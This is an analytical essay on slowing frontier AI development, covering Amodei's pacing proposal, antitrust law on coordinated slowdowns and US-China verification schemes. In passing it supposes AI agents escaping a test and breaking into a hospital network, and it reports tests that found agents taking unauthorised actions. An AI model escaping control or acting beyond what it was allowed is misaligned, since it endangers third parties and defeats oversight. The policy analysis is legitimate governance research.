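In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compares the situation to driving toward a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just slow down.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Even a 90-day wait would permit four generations of self-improvement a year, which supports his criticism of the waiting periods. The thresholds could slow progress much more, but only if the agency set them strictly and blocked models that failed.

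Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge models well, because they would have to decide model by model and scientists cannot yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They say an agency that approved models anyway would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". thezvi has a similar worry about risk assessments. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows, and he thinks less careful companies could evade a new requirement in the same way.

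This criticism applies less to a ban on everything above some level, because officials would not have to judge each model's safeguards. They would still have to decide when a system surpasses people, and current models already surpass people in some fields while failing in others. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent thought the pace about right. Public opinion doesn't settle the choice of proposal either, because people who want slower progress could support pacing, a pause or a ban.

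### China as a condition on slowing down

Hot Air argues that pacing is impossible because China will not join. Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, while Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement.

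The plan is good evidence that some Chinese researchers want to build what Amodei fears, but not that they can build it soon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also warns of a self-accelerating trend toward it. The Kimi result also calls for caution, because the gap between the countries is much wider by other measures.

Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. To protect the rest, he wants the US government to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and do more against distillation and the theft of model weights.

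Trump and Amodei both worry that China will catch up. Trump sees this as a reason not to slow down, and Amodei once reasoned in much the same way. In his essays on pacing, Amodei instead argues that the rivalry determines how much American companies can slow down and what the government must do to make that safe.

This version of the argument allows more caution, but makes that caution depend on export controls that smuggling and overseas data centres have repeatedly weakened. If the controls failed and the lead shrank, a company could cite China as a reason to speed up again. The argument also makes restrictions on Anthropic's Chinese competitors part of a safety plan, which is convenient for Anthropic even if the reasoning is right.

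thezvi asks whether China is really what stands in the way of a pause. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite one if every relevant party joined. Anthropic's position in June suggested that it might at least stop for a time on those terms. In November, however, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely as reasons alongside the danger from authoritarian states. Those two reasons would remain even if China agreed to stop.

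## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

Until Congress passes a law like the one Amodei wants, the companies can slow down together only by agreement, and such an agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

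### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, though an unwritten understanding between two competitors is enough. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1, even if its customers get worse products. Competitors are also allowed to watch one another and end up behaving alike. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because it described little more than similar behaviour.

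If competitors did agree, the court applies one of two standards. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning the court condemns them without asking how much harm they did or why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output. The court judges most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

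An agreement to produce less is legally risky because it has much the same effect as fixing prices. If every carmaker agreed to build fewer cars, car prices would rise even if the agreement never mentioned price. AI subscribers pay partly for monthly improvements, so an agreement among developers to improve their products more slowly gives subscribers less for the same money. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The case concerned a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league needs some common rules to exist, but it still ruled against the association.

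A concern for safety may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. AI companies have better evidence of danger than the engineers had, but they would make the same kind of argument, that competition forces them to risk other people's safety.

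The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the act, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The goodwill of the current administration is therefore not enough to protect a company from lawsuits.

### Five cases, from safer to riskier

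Suppose Google finds a prompt that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, and warns OpenAI because the prompt may work on OpenAI's models too. Both companies fix their models and keep competing. The FMF's agreement covers warnings like this. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers sharing information about threats lawful. The main danger is that a warning can reveal other information. If the flaw is in an unreleased model, for example, Google might disclose what the model can do or when it will launch, and rivals can use such information to coordinate their plans without an explicit deal.

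Sharing data on accounts that copy models is somewhat riskier, because the data concerns customers, some of whom are competitors. If Anthropic describes a suspicious account and OpenAI decides for itself whether to close the same customer's account with OpenAI, the exchange is fairly easy to defend. If the companies agree not to serve that customer, the customer could call the agreement a boycott.

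An exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may cover some of this. It lets private companies exchange signs of a cybersecurity threat without breaking antitrust law. But the act does not count conduct as a threat if it only breaks consumer terms of service, so the companies would need evidence of something more, such as hacking or fraud. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025, so the exemption lasts only as long as Congress keeps extending it.

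A common safety test requires a closer agreement between the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step towards one in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's public models. Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful too. The antitrust risk grows if the test shuts out smaller developers, or if the companies also agree on what happens when a model fails. Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a model with a certain ability would need safety certifications before its developer could continue. Companies that agreed to such checkpoints would be agreeing to limit what they produce after a failed test, as well as on how to measure danger.

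Felstead discusses a stricter version from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each developer would hire the same auditor, and if one company's model failed, the others would also have to pause some of their work. Felstead thinks this could amount to a joint restriction on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a respectable argument that it should be judged under the rule of reason.

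A company can legally match a rival's public pledge if it decides to do so independently. Altman, for example, could have decided alone when he promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei did. Matching a pledge in this way is safer than adopting a common test, which requires an agreement. But a court may not believe the decisions were separate, and may infer an agreement to hold back, which it would condemn outright. The court would be more suspicious if the companies had talked privately before making their pledges, or if a pledge took effect only if rivals followed. Anthropic's statement in June that it would pause if other leading developers did the same was closer to an offer than its later unilateral decision to delay a training run.

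OpenAI's charter contains a promise that falls between these cases. If a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent. Felstead therefore thinks that carrying out the promise might create an illegal agreement.

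An agreement to delay the next training run is the riskiest case. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise one another not to begin training a new model before March. Holland & Knight warns that if a court finds that an agreement's sole purpose is to restrict production, a safety justification is unlikely to save it. The companies could answer that courts have little experience with such arrangements, since that lack of experience has sometimes persuaded judges to use the rule of reason.

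Even then they would have to show a benefit to competition. They could say that customers would get a more reliable product. They would find it harder to count as a benefit the lower risk to people who never bought it, although protecting those people is a large part of the reason for the delay.

### The consumers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under this law on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in a federal court in California, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

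The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the supportive public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They say subscribers will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented the danger.

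This complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, without the leaked documents or insider's confession that expose most secret cartels. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Openness is no defence under the Sherman Act, and because the statements were public, the plaintiffs do not have to prove what the executives said.

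An antitrust case requires proof that the executives agreed to something. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", does not commit his company to any particular delay. The public replies set no common pace or date for the next model, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models later that month. The companies can therefore argue that their leaders shared an opinion but made no agreement.

In the complaint, the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence of intent. Neither statement proves much. Cautious companies ask for permission to do things that turn out to be legal, and Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) shows that Altman was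 talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety. He did not say that OpenAI would slow down without an exemption.

A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may be more useful to the plaintiffs. On 15 September he confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is evidence of private contact before the essay appeared. But the three companies were also planning their standards body, and talks about standards are much easier to defend than talks about pace. Internal documents could show what the companies discussed, and the plaintiffs may obtain some of them if the case isn't dismissed early.

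According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the complaint dates the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If this is the open letter that AI companies' employees published that month, it is weak evidence of an agreement, because employees do not normally commit their employer to anything by signing a letter.

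The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and have its dispute decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision does not settle whether the four companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

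### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The narrow waiver would let competitors discuss a danger, but not necessarily promise to delay a model because of it.

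The Trump administration uses "moat-digging" to mean that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also suggest how to structure safety talks without it. The accusation is more persuasive against a broad exemption than against a waiver covering only warnings about dangerous flaws.

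Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, think cooperation on safety needs no exemption. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees about joint tests and warnings but considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation. Miller, a lawyer at the firm, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

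The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers anonymously on 17 November. Most opposed one but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release because the developers' own incentives had proved inadequate. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear rules.

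These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bedoya and Kanter are probably right that existing law allows companies to warn one another and test models together. Amodei is right that some forms of pacing need government support, because an agreement to delay training carries much more legal risk. Most of what the FMF does therefore needs no exemption, but the companies would need one, or some other legal protection, to agree safely on a pace.

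### What the alternatives would protect

| Route | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Cooperation of a kind the agencies say they accept | Companies that private plaintiffs or states sue |
| Business review letter | A particular plan, from the Justice Department | The same lawsuits, and any change to the plan |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Most agreements to delay a model |
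| New exemption for sharing risk information | Warnings and help in dealing with a danger | Promises to slow down |
| Law binding every company | Whatever the law requires companies to do | Further promises among the companies |

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance fairly quickly. In 2000 they published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with no more than 20 per cent of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement among most of the frontier developers would have been unlikely to meet either condition, so new guidance would need a category for AI safety. The agencies did something similar in 2014, when they issued a statement reassuring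 companies about sharing cybersecurity information.

A business review letter is more specific. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's contributors liked this option, though one wanted prompt answers and another lacked confidence in today's agencies. The companies could use the letter to learn how officials view a common test before adopting it. The letter would not stop subscribers from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

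The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection to a narrower range of activities. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, even if the participants are competitors. If the companies notify the government and later lose a lawsuit, they pay only the plaintiffs' actual losses, instead of three times that amount.

The act would probably cover a contract to develop a shared test for biological risks. It probably would not cover a joint delay in releasing a model, because it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market, distribute or provide their products. Felstead thinks the act may not cover pauses in development either, and suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. The exclusion does not mention training, so a company could argue that it does not apply to a delayed training run. But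 the company would still have to explain how a promise to do less research counts as joint research.

The act also protects organisations that develop standards, if they are open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. This could help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave other developers a real say in it. However, the organisation's protection does not automatically extend to the companies that take part.

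Congress could also copy the cybersecurity exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier AI risk. This would remove most of the legal doubt about warnings. The draft does not mention pauses, and a promise to stop training would be hard to describe as assistance to a competitor.

A law that binds every company avoids most of these difficulties. If Congress required developers to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve its successor, each would be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise to its rivals, and Felstead says this would not violate antitrust law. The law would also bind Meta, which has refused to join a voluntary slowdown. Companies may generally lobby for such a law together, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government even when the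 result would reduce competition. The plaintiffs in the consumers' lawsuit say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption.

A court could also order companies to stop. In November 2026, four non-profits asked a California state court to prevent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They accuse the companies of breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering the public. Four of the companies are also defending themselves against another group's claim that they illegally agreed to slow down. Like a statute, an order against all five would replace their promises to one another with a legal duty. But it would be extraordinary for a state judge to give such an order, and it would not cover every developer.

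### National security and rivalry with China

National security is a weak defence in an ordinary antitrust case. Judges ask how an agreement affects competition, and one of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors argues that the engineers' case may prevent judges from weighing other benefits against a loss of competition. The contributor fears that if safety could excuse such a loss, companies would soon offer many other social and economic excuses. On this reasoning, companies could not defend an agreement to delay by saying that it made the country safer from AI, or an agreement to go faster by saying that it would beat China.

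Informal approval from officials gives competitors little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and encouraged their plan to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The precedent matters because White House officials have encouraged AI companies to agree on standards. The White House Accord gives its signatories no protection from antitrust lawsuits.

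Competition from China could still matter as a fact about the market. Under the rule of reason, courts treat an agreement as less harmful if customers can easily switch to another supplier. American companies could point to cheap Chinese open-weight models, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act allows courts to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate. That argument would be awkward for executives who tell Congress that Chinese models are well behind. It also wouldn't help if the court condemned the agreement outright, because the court would then not examine the market.

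A separate law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that help national defence. Companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

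In principle, an administration that considered runaway AI a threat to national defence could try to use section 708 to let companies agree to a pause. The Trump administration, which rejects a slowdown, would be more likely to sponsor an agreement against distillation.

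## An agreement between the United States and China

Even if antitrust law let American companies slow down together, their agreement would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. A slowdown in both countries would require an agreement between their governments, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. So far the two governments have agreed only on much smaller steps.

### What the two governments have agreed

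American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, suggested official talks on other military uses of AI as a next step.

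Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The proposals included a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. When Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

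*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", but researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. Trump said Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A binding agreement would need a clearer definition, because an agreement that covered only superintelligence in the researchers' sense would not apply to any existing model.

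War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental conflict. They do not restrain either country's AI development, and they include no verification or enforcement.

Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. On 10 November Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been technical talks but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech the same day that he expected the two sides to share methods for pre-release testing of models when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.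 A few days later the incident channel was still not working, and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention a separate session of the dialogue, a working channel or an exchange of testing methods. The leaders had therefore exchanged views by the deadline, but there is little public sign that the dialogue had become a regular process.

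The military agreement could go well beyond the one on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". If the agreement covers only the launch of an operation, a drone could still choose its own targets afterwards. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

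### From warnings to limits

Further agreements become harder as they require each country to reveal more or give up more speed.

| Possible agreement | What each country would give up | What the other would want to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Some secrecy about its failures | Whether a reported accident was really an accident |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists | Sales or open release of some models | Whether developers test and restrict those models |
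| Common safety tests | Some secrecy about methods and weaknesses | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Limits on training | Speed in building more capable models | Every large data centre |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Speed, and the chance of a runaway lead | How companies use AI in their own research |

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell the US government, which has to judge the incident serious enough to report. The Chinese government then has to receive the warning and decide whether to believe it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Paul Triolo's view that each government first needs a domestic system for reporting serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

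Neither country has such a system fully in place. No federal law makes American developers report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the White House Accord does not require them to notify regulators. The main American testing agency has an annual budget of only $15 million. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

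A channel also helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning would need to come with technical evidence that the other side could examine.

Both governments have an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, since a disease could spread to either country. But an agreement on this would require more of Chinese developers than of American ones, because most Chinese developers release open-weight models. They would have to test models before publishing them and sometimes keep the weights private. The Chinese government may be willing to consider this for its own reasons. Delo reports that officials from two Chinese agencies have visited laboratories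 to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

Common tests can start with methods already public. Sharing detailed test questions about hacking or pathogens is riskier, because they may reveal what a government knows about weapons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) and calls it modest and pragmatic. If the two governments acted in parallel, each could require similar tests of its own developers without inspecting the other's.

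Limits on training would be a much bigger step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous AI research, while people keep using current, safe applications. The two governments would have to agree on where to set the limit. Washington would probably reject a cap at the size of today's largest American models, because American developers would have to stop scaling up immediately while smaller Chinese projects could continue up to the cap. Beijing would probably reject a freeze at each country's present level, because it would preserve the American lead.

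Recursive self-improvement is even harder to limit. A company can use the same model and chips to serve customers and to do AI research, so an outsider who knew how much computing power the company used would not know what the company used it for.

### How one country could check the other

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is a detailed attempt to work out how such checks might operate. It brings together 12 American, Chinese and other researchers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jeffrey Ding.

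Their approach starts by turning a broad goal into a specific claim that an outsider can check. "This country develops AI safely" is too vague, but a checkable version might be "No data centre on an agreed list used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model in the first half of 2027."

The next step is to choose how to test the claim. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For the training limit, oversight could mean an auditor examining the developer's records and interviewing its staff. A proof could use cryptography to show that the recorded training run produced the model now in use. Infrastructure checks could use equipment in the data centre to look for other large runs. To cheat, a developer would then have to deceive the auditor, keep its records consistent with the proof and hide the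 extra computing.

Some of these mechanisms are more developed than others, according to the paper, and finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, since each government would probably not accept a monitoring device designed only by the other side.

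*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, is more optimistic. It finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. It estimates that they could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Earlier agreements suggest that rivals will sometimes accept intrusive checks. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit declared chemical plants in both countries under rules that protect trade secrets. The convention also lets members demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so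 in its first 25 years, so governments may be reluctant to use even a strong right to inspect. Inspectors can also recognise missiles and chemicals more easily than a forbidden computation.

#### Declared data centres

Governments could exchange lists of their large data centres, then use satellite images, electricity records and chip sales data to look for any left off the lists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 as a scale at which outsiders could detect a secret site. The paper cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that there is too little research on active concealment.

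The figure still helps to show how much a cheat could do. If each chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum, 10,000 chips would need between nine and ten months to reach 10^26 calculations and almost eight years to reach 10^27, the size of today's largest training runs. A hidden site just below the limit would therefore be a poor place to train a frontier model, unless training became much more efficient or the developer linked several sites. It would be large enough for many smaller research experiments, which matter more to an agreement on recursive self-improvement.

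#### Chip-level records

Chips or the equipment around them could record where the chips are and what they do. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on a chip's location, user and use that the United States could introduce in about a year. They designed the checks for export controls but say these could also help monitor international agreements.

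That origin is a weakness, because Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia's chips of containing security risks and would have reason to distrust a reporting system that Washington first used to restrict China's supply. Smuggled chips might also lack the system, and Huawei would have to build something similar into its own chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem of trust by fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If both countries had the fingerprints, a developer who later presented a false record of the traffic would risk discovery. Inspectors would still have to work out what the recorded computation was for. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo argues that verification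 technologies could let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other.

#### Inspections

Foreign inspectors on a site visit can learn almost nothing about what a computer is computing by standing beside it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. So they need technical tools, but developers will resist any tool that could expose their model's weights or methods.

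Cryptography may help verify an agreement. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing the data. For example, a developer might show that its model passed a safety test while keeping the weights secret. Some Nvidia chips already support a limited form of confidential computing, though protecting the most sensitive work would require large investments in data-centre security. A proof also covers only the data the developer supplies, so it would not reveal a second, secret model.

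Employees might expose a violation of the agreement. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists legal protection for whistleblowers as a method of verification, and says companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. But such protection is least likely to work where an employee could go to prison for revealing state secrets to a foreign government.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which deals with the harder problem of checking research, warns that evaders could use research on verification as a guide. Governments would also have to decide how to respond when they catch a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the choice of proportionate penalties to future work. If the only response were to resume racing, one government might ignore a small violation,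 and the other might then try a larger one.

### What companies can do without their governments

The third step in Amodei's September plan leaves negotiations with China to governments and limits cooperation to what they can verify. Companies would still do much of the work, because they own the models, keep the records and understand the data centres that inspectors would visit. Outside evaluators at American companies might produce evidence to show Beijing, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators hired by those companies.

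Scientists and company staff have also met Chinese experts informally. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had attended two meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the White House's knowledge. The Safe AI Forum, which published the November verification paper, also runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings that produced the Beijing "red lines" of 2024. Participants in such meetings cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can test ideas before officials have to defend them in public, and some of them advise their governments.

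American companies can do a few things directly. They can publish safety research for everyone, warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in a model it has already released, or sign the same public commitments as Chinese companies, as they did with Zhipu in Seoul. Giving private technical help is harder because it may require an export licence. A promise between OpenAI and DeepSeek to delay training would raise the same antitrust questions as one between OpenAI and Google, since it would affect American customers.

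DeepSeek would also be unlikely to make such a promise without Beijing's approval, and OpenAI could not check whether DeepSeek was keeping it. American developers also publicly accuse their Chinese competitors of copying their models, which makes cooperation harder. The companies could prepare an agreement to slow down, but they could hardly carry it out on their own.

### Rivalry and shared danger

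Vice President JD Vance summarized the case against an agreement when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know whether a pause was a good idea, because China might not pause too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations now allow, VOA reported. He said China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

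Others think a shared danger could be enough. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set common warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, as lasting restraint requires in the two-player game. Some Chinese experts also want more than declarations. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* after British tests found 19 unauthorised actions by agents using American models.

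The Cold War gives each view some support. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests despite their rivalry, but the arms race continued. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China has long refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller.

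This history raises doubts about Anthropic's view that safety talks will go best if the United States is far ahead. A large lead may make Americans more willing to talk, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead has made it easier for him to do so. But a country that is far behind has a reason to reject limits that would keep it there. Washington and Beijing might therefore each be most willing to accept limits on training when the other is least willing.

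Events since September fit a middle position. Washington announced new limits on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the two leaders still met and discussed AI. Despite their rivalry, the two countries have agreed on measures that slow neither of them down. A joint slowdown would require both to give up a great deal. Trump opposes one, and the Chinese officials and experts who have responded to Amodei mostly reject his version of it.

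A serious accident could change their minds, as the missile crisis did in 1962. They might then want an agreement within weeks, but the Oxford report estimates that the checks would take a few years to build, assuming serious work has already begun.
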